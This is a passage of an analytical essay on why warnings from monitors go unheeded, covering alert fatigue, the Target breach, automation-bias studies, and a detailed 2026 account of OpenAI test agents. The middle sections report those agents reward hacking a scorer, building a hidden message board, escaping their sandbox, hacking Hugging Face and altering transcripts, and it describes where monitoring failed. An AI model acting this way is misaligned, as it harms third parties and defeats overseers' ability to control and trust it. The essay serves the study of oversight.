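The hospital evidence supports the objection that overriding most alerts is good judgement. If nine alerts in ten don't matter, a doctor who accepts most of them wastes time and may harm patients by withholding drugs they need. A target for reducing overrides would make that doctor look better than a careful colleague.

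The objection is weaker where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Someone who dismissed every alert in the network example would be right 99% of the time but would miss every intruder. If an alert takes ten minutes to read and an analyst costs $100 an hour, the company spends roughly $1,700 to find each true alert, since only about one in 100 is true. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's 2024 estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. At those figures, reading every alert saves money if more than about one in 2,900 true alerts would otherwise have led to a breach of average cost.

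At the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, with one true alert in 10,000, finding each true alert would cost about $167,000. Reading every alert would pay for itself only if at least one in 29 true alerts would otherwise have led to such a breach. Leaving most alerts unread could therefore be sensible at that centre, even if it could be reckless at the company in the example.

Analysts also have to dismiss the right alerts. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face constant false alarms start to suppress whole categories of alerts and rely too heavily on the tool's severity score as they skim, which creates blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. The results from Uetz and colleagues show why severity is a poor guide. Ranking alerts by severity scored 0.72 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so in some of their datasets it probably did little better than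 a random order.

### The Target breach

In November 2013, thieves entered the network of Target, one of the largest American retailers, with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put malicious software on the tills and took about 40 million card numbers, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and expert analyses, reconstructs the warnings:

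- Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of its servers.
- On 30 November, a separate detection system made by the company FireEye raised urgent alerts about the same server, as the thieves installed software to move the stolen data out.
- On 2 December, the thieves began updating that software, which set off more alerts, and the data started to leave.
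- On 12 December, the US Department of Justice told Target about the breach.

FireEye's system could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to.

People who could have acted on the alerts read them but misjudged them. *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014) reports that a security team in Bangalore received the alerts on 30 November and notified the team at head office in Minneapolis. Target said that its security team had evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow-up". The finance chief, John Mulligan, told the Senate committee that security officials had evaluated some of the intruders' activity, according to the Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*.

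In the team's defence, a Target spokeswoman told Dark Reading (*Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*) that the company logged a "vast number of technical events" every week. FireEye's alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary". According to IT Voice, two outside security experts thought Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day. Senate Commerce Committee staff also thought the team could have mistaken the alert for a false positive if the system often raised alarms.

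The experts were estimating, and the number of alerts FireEye raised matters less than the number Bangalore passed on to head office, because someone in Bangalore had already picked those out. Head office had good reason to discount another alert if Bangalore passed on hundreds a day, but the message was much stronger evidence if it passed on only a few a week. The Senate staff report gives neither the number raised nor the number passed on.

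The antivirus software had also flagged the same server two days earlier. Risk-based alerting would prioritize a server flagged by different detectors, although the match is easier to spot for someone who already knows which server to look at. It is unclear whether anyone at Target compared the two warnings. Even if head office thought the alert was probably false, sending someone to examine one server would have taken little effort, and it had two days to do so before the stolen data began to leave.

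## What AI developers' monitors reported and what their leaders knew

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent here is a language model that works through a task by itself, running commands on a computer and reading the results.) OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. But as at Target, people had looked at a correct warning before the damage occurred. One group of OpenAI staff had seen an agent misbehaving in May, and another had investigated the problem in June.

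Companies rarely publish a dated list of the warnings they received about their own AI agents. OpenAI published one in a technical report on 26 August 2026, so readers can ask what someone knew on each date and how far that knowledge spread.

### The test and the message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI left out some of the safeguards on the models its customers use, to measure what the models could do without them.

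Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all fetched software packages from a shared store, a program called Artifactory, and began leaving notes for each other there. They later reached the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, some of which were previously unknown.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because they had already worked out how to produce the answers and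 OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these runs. About 1,200 used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack, running their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copying four private code repositories.

### The record, date by date

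The table sets OpenAI's dates against the five places where a report can fail.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | Who knew it | Where the process failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | An "internal team" | Unclear: the team did not report it, or a relay held it back |
| 27 June | Agents in a test were using the store as a message board and a way into the network | Security responders and on-call staff | They misread the danger, or understood it and did not act |
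| 5–7 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the store | Responders and their leaders | The message board's importance did not reach the leaders, or they missed or misread it |
| 8–18 July | Nothing about the new activity, on the published record | Nobody | No monitor reported it |
| 19 July | Someone or something was misusing the store's credentials | Responders | They understood and acted, but took over five hours |
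| 20 July | The agents held Hugging Face credentials | Responders, then Hugging Face | No failure: the two companies compared notes |

Several of these entries are uncertain because OpenAI reports what its staff did in more detail than what they thought.

### The team that saw an agent in May

On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking whether another agent had it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the store. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

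OpenAI does not say what the team did next. The team may have told nobody, like the corporal in the bridge example who takes the engineers for workmen. Or it may have told a manager who took the matter no further, like the company that logs the corporal's message without passing it on.

The team may have innocently taken the agents' behavior for routine reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by a route its designers did not intend. OpenAI describes this as a long-standing problem that occurs in all leading models. Most of the cheating it finds consists of looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code, and someone who sees this regularly could easily treat a new case as more of the same. But OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart and, in many cases, offline. Breaking both restrictions was more serious than looking up an answer, even if the aim was the same.

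### The alert of 27 June

On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store and created two accounts for themselves. The next day a security tool flagged scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

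Two weeks before the breach, people at OpenAI had established that agents that should have been isolated were communicating and getting around the network's boundaries. The monitor had worked, somebody had read its alert, and the investigation had found the right cause, but the process failed when someone had to decide what the finding meant.

The staff may have mistaken the network scanning for an agent doing its assignment in the wrong place, since ExploitGym asks agents to hack. Israeli analysts in 1973 had a similarly convenient explanation when they took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise. If the staff did misread the scanning, then in Endsley's terms they perceived the facts and roughly understood what was happening, but failed to foresee where it would lead.

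Or they may have understood the danger and let the run continue because stopping it would have been costly or because they thought the decision belonged to someone else. OpenAI wrote that they "advised", which suggests that someone else had the final say, but the wording does not show who received the advice or whether that person heard about the message board.

Weak evidence suggests that the June responders misread the alert. Someone who realised that agents were breaking through the network's defences would probably have checked how much of the store they controlled. The earliest discovery of an unauthorised account that OpenAI mentions was on 5 July, although the agents had created theirs before the June alert. The June responders could have found the accounts and left them alone, but that would be harder to explain than a failure to look.

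### What was "not apparent to leaders" in July

The agents sent so much traffic through the store that it stopped working late on 4 July. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found that agents had taken control of the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to take control. On 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. They also replaced the store with a fresh copy, which happened to erase the message board. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July.

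OpenAI says the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detection and response at the time, even though responders had identified the board only eight days earlier.

That phrase covers more than one kind of failure. If the leaders did not know that the board existed, the June finding either never reached them or was in a file they could have opened but did not notice. If they knew that agents had exchanged messages but not why it mattered, they misread the information they had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, adds that the company did not yet understand the "broader containment and alignment implications" of the board and the internet access. That statement is consistent with a misreading, but it would also be true if the leaders had never heard of the board.

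Either way, what the leaders believed differed from what the organisation had found. OpenAI's own security responders made the June finding, so it was probably as easy to obtain as the full message in the company's log in the bridge example. A leader would have had to ask whether anyone had seen agents misusing the store before.

The leaders understood part of the problem. They treated the episode as a software security flaw, and within about two days their teams fixed the flaw they had found. But if the leaders had known that agents had been cooperating through the store since May, they would have had reason to expect the agents to look for another way out.

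The earliest new test runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's timeline records an agent reaching an outside website at six minutes past midnight. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board. Wiping the old board had not changed the model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the board and internet access were available.

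The division of labour at OpenAI may have contributed. OpenAI acknowledges that unexpected agent behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require several specialist teams. A security team naturally looks for a vulnerability in the software, whereas researchers who study model behaviour would be quicker to ask why isolated agents were helping each other. This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, but OpenAI has not published which teams received the June and July findings, so we cannot establish that it happened here.

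OpenAI's two accounts also differ slightly about blame. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says that they "should have", which implies that staff ought to have acted on what they knew. Both note that this judgment was made in hindsight.

### The days without an alert

OpenAI's timeline contains no alert between 5 July and 19 July, when the attack on Hugging Face took place. This was a failure at the first step of reporting, as when a patrol never reports.

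A language model working on a task usually writes out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought, and a program called a monitor can check this text for signs of misconduct. OpenAI had monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests, where they might have detected the problem. It says the system it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

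That claim is plausible. During the attack, one agent wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token", which is much harder to mistake for part of the test than a network scan. But OpenAI made the comparison afterwards, when it knew what to look for and had improved its monitors accordingly. The claim is also only about sending a page. In June, staff received an alert and found the message board, but the run continued. A page on 10 July would have given the company another chance to stop the agents if whoever received it judged the situation differently than staff had in June.

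The message board first appeared during training in May, when OpenAI says it was already monitoring many training runs. OpenAI does not say whether the monitors covered those particular runs, or whether one of them drew the internal team's attention to the agent. If a monitor did flag the agent, the problem in May was much more like the problem in June.

### How two companies found that they were investigating one attack

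Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was affected. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own tests.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual use of credentials belonging to the store. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs at 17:37. They understood the alert well enough to act on it, but by then, five and a half hours later, agents had read 956 stored secrets and gained control of one of the underlying machines. That delay might be acceptable with a human intruder, but it was too long with these agents.

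The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. As in the hidden-profile experiments, each company held facts that made sense of the other's, and they made the connection the same day they exchanged the relevant ones.

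Hugging Face's monitoring had worked better. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorts its security records to separate real signals from "the daily noise", and that a correlation between those signals revealed the compromise. This method resembles risk-based alerting. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access about two days later, on 13 July.

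OpenAI took another week to discover that its own agents were responsible, but this does not show that its staff read the evidence less well than Hugging Face's did. Any sign of an outsider running commands on Hugging Face's servers was alarming, because no outsider was allowed to do so. OpenAI was running a hacking test, so its responders had to distinguish unauthorized hacking from the hacking it had requested. Hugging Face's account may also be flattering, since the company is describing the success of its own system.

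### Twelve hundred agents and no warning

The agents were in the best position to report the attack. Wijk and colleagues obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including written reasoning, from nearly all the agents that had used the main board. They had an AI program search these for agents that considered telling a human about hacking, cheating or other misconduct by fellow agents. The program returned ten cases, of which three to six were genuine. The agent did not go on to alert anyone in any of these cases.

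In these few cases, none of the agents looked for a way to reach a person. In their reasoning, one treated reporting as outside its task, and another wrote "We can notify? No user." Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, where the readers were other agents.

Some agents refused to join the attack. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and wrote that it should not take part. A refusal of this kind is not much more useful to an overseer than participation, because the agent does not report the attack.

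The search could have missed a case, because it relied on analysis programs that the researchers call "often-unreliable". Those programs ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved. But a warning that reached OpenAI would presumably appear in its timeline, and none does. The finding that nobody received a warning from an agent is therefore more certain than the count of agents that considered giving one.

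It is less clear what this shows about the agents' willingness to report. A soldier has a duty to report and a superior to report to. The published accounts do not mention any instruction to report misconduct or anywhere to send a report, so the agents' willingness has not been tested. We know only that they invented several channels for talking to each other but none for reporting.

### Whether the transcripts counted as available information

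The agents described much of what they were doing in plain words, and they rarely appeared to be hiding it from people. OpenAI had these descriptions on file, but Wijk and colleagues say that the transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours. Reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

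Nobody could have read them during the attack. The information was usable only if a program first read it and passed on the important parts, and that program would have the same faults as any other relay.

The investigators ran into some of those faults themselves. They spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits over six days on programs that searched and summarised the transcripts. They found that these programs often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but the summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second program to review the episode, it suggested that the first program might have overstated the concern.

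Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the programs had misled them intentionally, but the effect on the reader was the same as if a person passing on the report had softened it. They caught this example only because they went back and checked it.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had replaced the recorded result of a command with something else. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests aimed at the scorer, not human readers. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. If the monitors do read the altered record, a summary could accurately reflect it and still mislead the person in charge.

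### How many alerts did people see?

The three alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July stand out because we know what followed. To judge the people who read them, we would need to know how many other alerts they handled, as with the alerts at Target.

OpenAI has not given that number for its security alerts. It says its monitors covered "a significant majority" of its staff's coding-agent use before the incident, but doesn't say how many sessions they reviewed, how many alerts they raised or how many of those alerts a person read. We therefore can't tell how often those monitors were right, or whether the staff had learned to expect false alarms.

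A high percentage for coding agents also doesn't measure monitoring of the tests, where coverage was zero. Someone who knew only that OpenAI monitored most of its internal agents might have been reassured by the quiet days after 8 July. But because the tests weren't monitored, the quiet was no better evidence that all was well than silence from Israel's listening devices in 1973 would have been if nobody had switched them on. No published evidence shows whether OpenAI's leaders made this mistake.

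### Two cases outside the Hugging Face incident

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar problem with its own tests. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The dates alone don't show whether an alert went off during those months. If none did, the delay was a failure to report, like OpenAI's between 8 and 18 July, but if one did and someone dismissed it, the case is closer to what happened on 27 June.

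In an earlier case at OpenAI, employees read the warning and discussed it at length. In June 2025, OpenAI identified and banned a ChatGPT account over content about violence. The account belonged to the person who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated what to do and that some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI later said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

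Nobody had lost or overlooked this report, and it is not obvious that anyone misread it. Someone could have thought that the user might become violent one day and still have concluded, correctly under the rule's wording, that the danger was not imminent. The shooting came eight months later. The fault may therefore have been in the threshold rather than in the staff's understanding of the report. To judge the threshold fairly, we would also need to know how many accounts with similar content belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

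### What the companies have not published

OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report when it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report that followed is detailed and partly unflattering. It admits that OpenAI staff had found the message board in June, and the admission is more credible because OpenAI did not have to make it.

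Almost everything known about what people at OpenAI knew and did comes from OpenAI itself. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though OpenAI supplied their computing credits, and they worked on its premises with more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. Their investigation covered the agents, but not OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation process or the events before 26 June. They read hardly any material from before 7 July and did not check who knew what on 27 June or 5 July.

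OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside investigators' report. The investigators write that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. They acknowledge that their wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

The two reports quote dozens of passages in which agents explain why they joined the attack or refused to, but nothing from the internal team that wrote in May, the on-call staff who let the test continue in June, or the leaders who approved its return in July. The Agranat Commission could check testimony against documents from the time. The equivalent evidence for OpenAI would be the incident tickets, the messages between teams and interviews with the people who made the decisions. OpenAI says it is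 still reviewing how its processes shaped the response.

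## Do people read automated reports any better?

OpenAI has published what its staff did after each alert, but little about how they understood it. Experiments can measure understanding more directly because the researchers control the program that gives the advice, so they know when it is wrong and can see whether people notice. Most participants have been students or members of the public, so the results are only a rough guide to how a safety team would behave.

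### Whether seeing the reasons helps

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles, such as drones or robot boats, for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. On half of the missions, graphs also showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account, so an attentive student could spot a condition it had left out. After every mission, the students learned whether the program had been right.

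With the reasons on screen, students accepted 91% of the correct recommendations, up from about 86%. They rejected 73% of the wrong ones, up from 72%, a difference small enough to be chance. Because three-quarters of the recommendations were correct, showing the reasons raised the share of correct choices by about four percentage points (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1).

About half of the students also saw how confident the program was. The labels were accurate: the program was right 90% of the time when "highly" confident and 60% of the time when "somewhat" confident. Uncertainty absorption removes this kind of information from a report, but restoring it made no overall difference. The cautious label made students more suspicious of right and wrong recommendations alike, and the confident label made them more accepting of both. They rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations that carried the cautious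 label and 64% of those that carried the confident one. On the confident recommendations, they chose the right vehicle about 88% of the time (0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.64), slightly less than the 90% they would have achieved by accepting every one.

In these missions, the reasons always came with a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested reasons with and without a recommendation in a similar task with 142 students. When the program recommended a vehicle, students who could see its calculations chose correctly 91% of the time, significantly more often than students who could not. When it made no recommendation, seeing the calculations did not significantly help. The researchers conclude that the extra information improved choices only alongside a recommendation. The evidence that the benefit depends on a recommendation is weak,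 because a direct comparison of the benefit in the two situations found no significant difference (p = 0.28).

On every mission, the students who saw the calculations also had to judge whether they were accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The drop is tiny, though it fits the worry that people check less when a program has already given them an answer. The high scores are more striking, because the calculations were faulty on roughly a third of the missions, and a student who always answered "accurate" would have been right only about two-thirds of the time. People can evidently check a program's work well when it fits into a few graphs and someone asks them whether it is right.

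A harder task gave less encouraging results. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, had 126 people steer a ship around a screen and work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. In earlier experiments, people without help had identified the ship about half the time. A program that highlighted the most likely ship was right 87% of the time, and people who could see its choice were right 75% of the time. In DARPA's RAID games, a program had read the same reports better than the staff did. In this experiment, people did worse than the program even though they could see its answer.

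They also followed the program on 71% of the trials where it was wrong, which looks like automation bias. But they overruled it too often as well. They followed it on 87% of all trials, so they overruled it about 13 times in every 100. The published averages imply that the program was right in about nine of those 13 cases and wrong in about four.

Half of the participants also saw a sentence explaining the program's choice, such as how many of its recent moves the highlighted ship had spent shadowing theirs. They trusted the program more on average (5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0), but their accuracy was not significantly different and they did not catch significantly more of the program's mistakes. Patton and colleagues suggest that people were too busy keeping track of the ships to use the explanation. An overseer who trusts a monitor more because of its explanations may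 therefore be no better at noticing when it is wrong.

### Who changes their mind for a machine

People also bring expectations about AI to the task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

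How likely people were to change their answer after advice from an AI depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. The chance was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the overconfidence of people who know a little about a subject. The fall is less certain because the 16% comes from the end of a fitted curve, where there were few people. Three-quarters of all participants scored below about 0.31 on the index of AI background, and the highest score was 0.86.

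The description of the adviser mattered too. People changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing and training. When they read that the adviser was still in training, they changed their answers more often for the AI.

These figures show how readily people changed their answers when given advice, but not how often the advice misled them. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and counted every change of answer, including changes for the better. Participants had also identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft on average, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to somebody else. AI developers' safety staff would presumably score near the top of the index. The study suggests that a program would sway them less than it would sway most people, but not that they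 would be better at judging when to follow its advice.

### When a program writes the summary

In all these experiments, the program's output was short. A language model that summarises an agent's long logs can leave out the doubts they contain, just as a human relay can.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a result as true of a whole category, put it in the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation. One abstract reported that particular weekly doses of a diabetes drug had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them, which goes further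 than the reported result.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of finding a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. When the models summarized abstracts, asking them to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. But the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and asking one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for accuracy reduced the number of broad conclusions from 31 in 100 to 24.

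Changing "was associated" to "is associated" is enough to count as a broad conclusion, though some of these changes would mislead nobody. The human summaries also set a high standard, because they were written by specialists for other specialists, and a tired staff officer might do much worse.

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) later tested directly whether models preserve statements of doubt. The researchers took 1,200 clinical documents and marked 9,184 phrases that expressed how certain a finding was, such as "possible pneumonia". Three newer but fairly small models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then summarised the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them for patients. When the models kept a finding, they preserved its original level of certainty less than half the time. They turned about two in five of these findings into definite statements,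 and added doubt to only 1% to 2%.

This closely resembles uncertainty absorption, because a reader who sees only "pneumonia" cannot tell that anyone was unsure. Most of the errors also go in the same direction, so reading several summaries by the same model would not cancel them out and might make the reader more confident in the mistake.

In its summaries for clinicians, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 50% of the marked findings and gave 46% of those their original level of certainty. If we treat a summary as one relay in Downs's chain, about 23% of the findings arrived intact after one relay. With explicit instructions to preserve uncertainty, the two rates rose to 62% and 63%, and about 39% arrived intact.

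Some of the missing findings may not have mattered, since a summary has to leave things out. About a third of the marked phrases stated plainly that a condition was absent, so the figures do not measure only lost expressions of doubt. Du and colleagues used a program to find and match the phrases, and reviewers judged that it had extracted 82% of a sample correctly. They did not have clinicians summarise the same documents, so the test cannot show whether a human relay would have kept more. The test also left out the largest current models, which may do better.

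### People who approve what agents do

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they act. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second had a model review each action. The third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

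About 40% of the unrequested actions went ahead when people decided on each one, 46% with the model's review, and 60% under people's own rules. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules were not too permissive on paper, but people then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in that group. They saw about 11 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who decided on everything, so fatigue is unlikely to explain why they approved more. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan's study was not designed to test that.

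Approving an action is also weak evidence that someone misunderstood it. A person may see that the agent exceeded its instructions and still be happy with the result, especially in a simulation that involves no real money or messages. The same difficulty arose with doctors who overrode warnings.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed software changes that AI agents had proposed to public projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

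Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who trusted the agents more but still checked carefully would have kept commenting. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on, so approvals and comments will tend to move in opposite directions even if every review is careful. The agents also received updates during the period. If their code improved, approving more of it would have been sensible, but the researchers did not measure whether it had.

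An agent's actions may leave no trace in the finished code, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, so someone who reviews only the code may miss them. The paper cites usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble. Whether that is safer depends on whether they interrupt at the right moments, which these data do not show.

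### How far the comparison with a military staff holds

An overseer who relies on automated monitors gets too many reports, much as a general with 100 patrols does. The tests of summaries show that condensing reports can do similar damage whether an officer or a program does it.

Serious events are rare in both settings, but they were common in the experiments. The programs that gave advice were wrong in 13% to 25% of cases, and Yan's agent overstepped in seven of 18 actions. Real overseers see far fewer mistakes to learn from, so they may do worse than these results suggest.

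The experiments also didn't reproduce a busy reader, since the participants had nothing else to do. The reviewers in Yu's study had other things to do, and their typical response time to a proposed change rose from 3.9 hours early on to 13.5 hours later on, which may mean that requests were piling up. A company can hire more people to read alerts, but it can't as easily add to the few who have the authority to halt an important training run.

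There are also four differences that ought to favour the monitor.

**A program has no promotion to lose**, which should remove one reason for softening bad news. This could narrow the gap, but none of these studies compared a monitor with a subordinate who had bad news to report. The summaries also show that a program can distort what it relays in a consistent direction without having a career to protect. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a possible cause. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer confident answers, models will learn to leave out doubts. If this conjecture is right, training can have some of the same effect as wanting to please a superior. The employee who passes the monitor's alert to a manager also still has a career to protect, and so a reason to soften it.

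**An overseer can easily question a program again.** It can answer a hundred follow-up questions, whereas a patrol may be out of reach or resent being asked twice. Some evidence suggests that asking again recovers lost information. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash single passages and asked how certain each finding was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time, although it had often lost the same kind of information when summarising. But the researchers knew which findings to ask about. An overseer who reads "pneumonia" has no reason to ask whether the source said "possible pneumonia", and none of these studies measured whether follow-up questions left the reader better informed.

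The vehicle experiments come closest to such a measurement, because their graphs gave students the answer to "why?" before they had to ask. The graphs improved students' choices in the task, which is evidence of a narrower gap. But the students caught hardly any more of the program's mistakes, and catching mistakes is the main reason to question a monitor.

**It keeps the full record.** This helps after an event, as when the Hugging Face investigators checked a summary against the original transcript. During an event, the benefit depends on how much there is to read. Students checked a few graphs very accurately in under 20 seconds, but nobody could read a million-word transcript that fast. The reviewers in Yu's study could see the complete proposed changes, yet they commented on them less as time went on. A full record can help if someone reads the relevant part in time, but these studies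 do not show that overseers of long-running agents do.

An automatic block can stop an activity before anyone understands it. This might prevent much of the harm that a comprehension gap causes, although it doesn't close the gap. The block works only if the agent can't control it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on after she told it to stop.

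The evidence that automatic blocking works better than a person is weak. In Yan's experiment, somewhat more unrequested actions went ahead when a model reviewed the actions than when people judged every action themselves. People could have blocked whole categories of action by choosing "never", but for most rules they preferred to decide later. They may have had good reason, since "never spend money" would also have blocked purchases they wanted.

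Stopping also does not show when it is safe to start again. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026, an agent was back on the internet within hours.

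## What has been tried to close the gap

The oldest remedy for a comprehension gap is for the commander to send someone he trusts to look, and the newest is to stop an activity without waiting for anyone to understand it. Armies, hospitals and AI companies have also tried asking subordinates what they have understood, appointing someone to disagree, letting the person nearest the event decide, and reducing the number of alarms.

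### Going round the relays

Van Creveld used the term "directed telescope" for an observer whom a commander sends to look at one part of the battle and report straight back to him. Napoleon used senior aides to look into large matters, such as the state of a whole corps, and young orderly officers to ride out and see whether a road would bear guns or a bridge still stood. No staff officer could shorten or soften their reports. Van Creveld thought a commander should use his routine reports to decide what to ask, then send an observer to find the answer.

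In the Second World War the British army created the GHQ Liaison Regiment, known as Phantom. Its small teams went forward with their own radios and told higher headquarters directly where the leading troops were. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery also had a few young liaison officers who drove to the fighting each day and briefed him in the evening.

If a fact passes through four relays, each of which passes on 80% of what matters, it reaches the commander 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If an observer has also seen it and has an 80% chance of reporting it, at least one version arrives 88% of the time (1 − 0.59 × 0.2). But if the commander has ten places to look and sends the observer to one at random, the figure drops to 46%. The method therefore depends on where he sends the observer, and a commander who is sure that a bridge is safe will send him elsewhere.

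The evidence that directed telescopes help consists mostly of historical anecdotes, many about successful generals. Napoleon also had his aides when he lost in Russia in 1812 and at Waterloo. Nobody has compared armies that used such observers with similar armies that did not.

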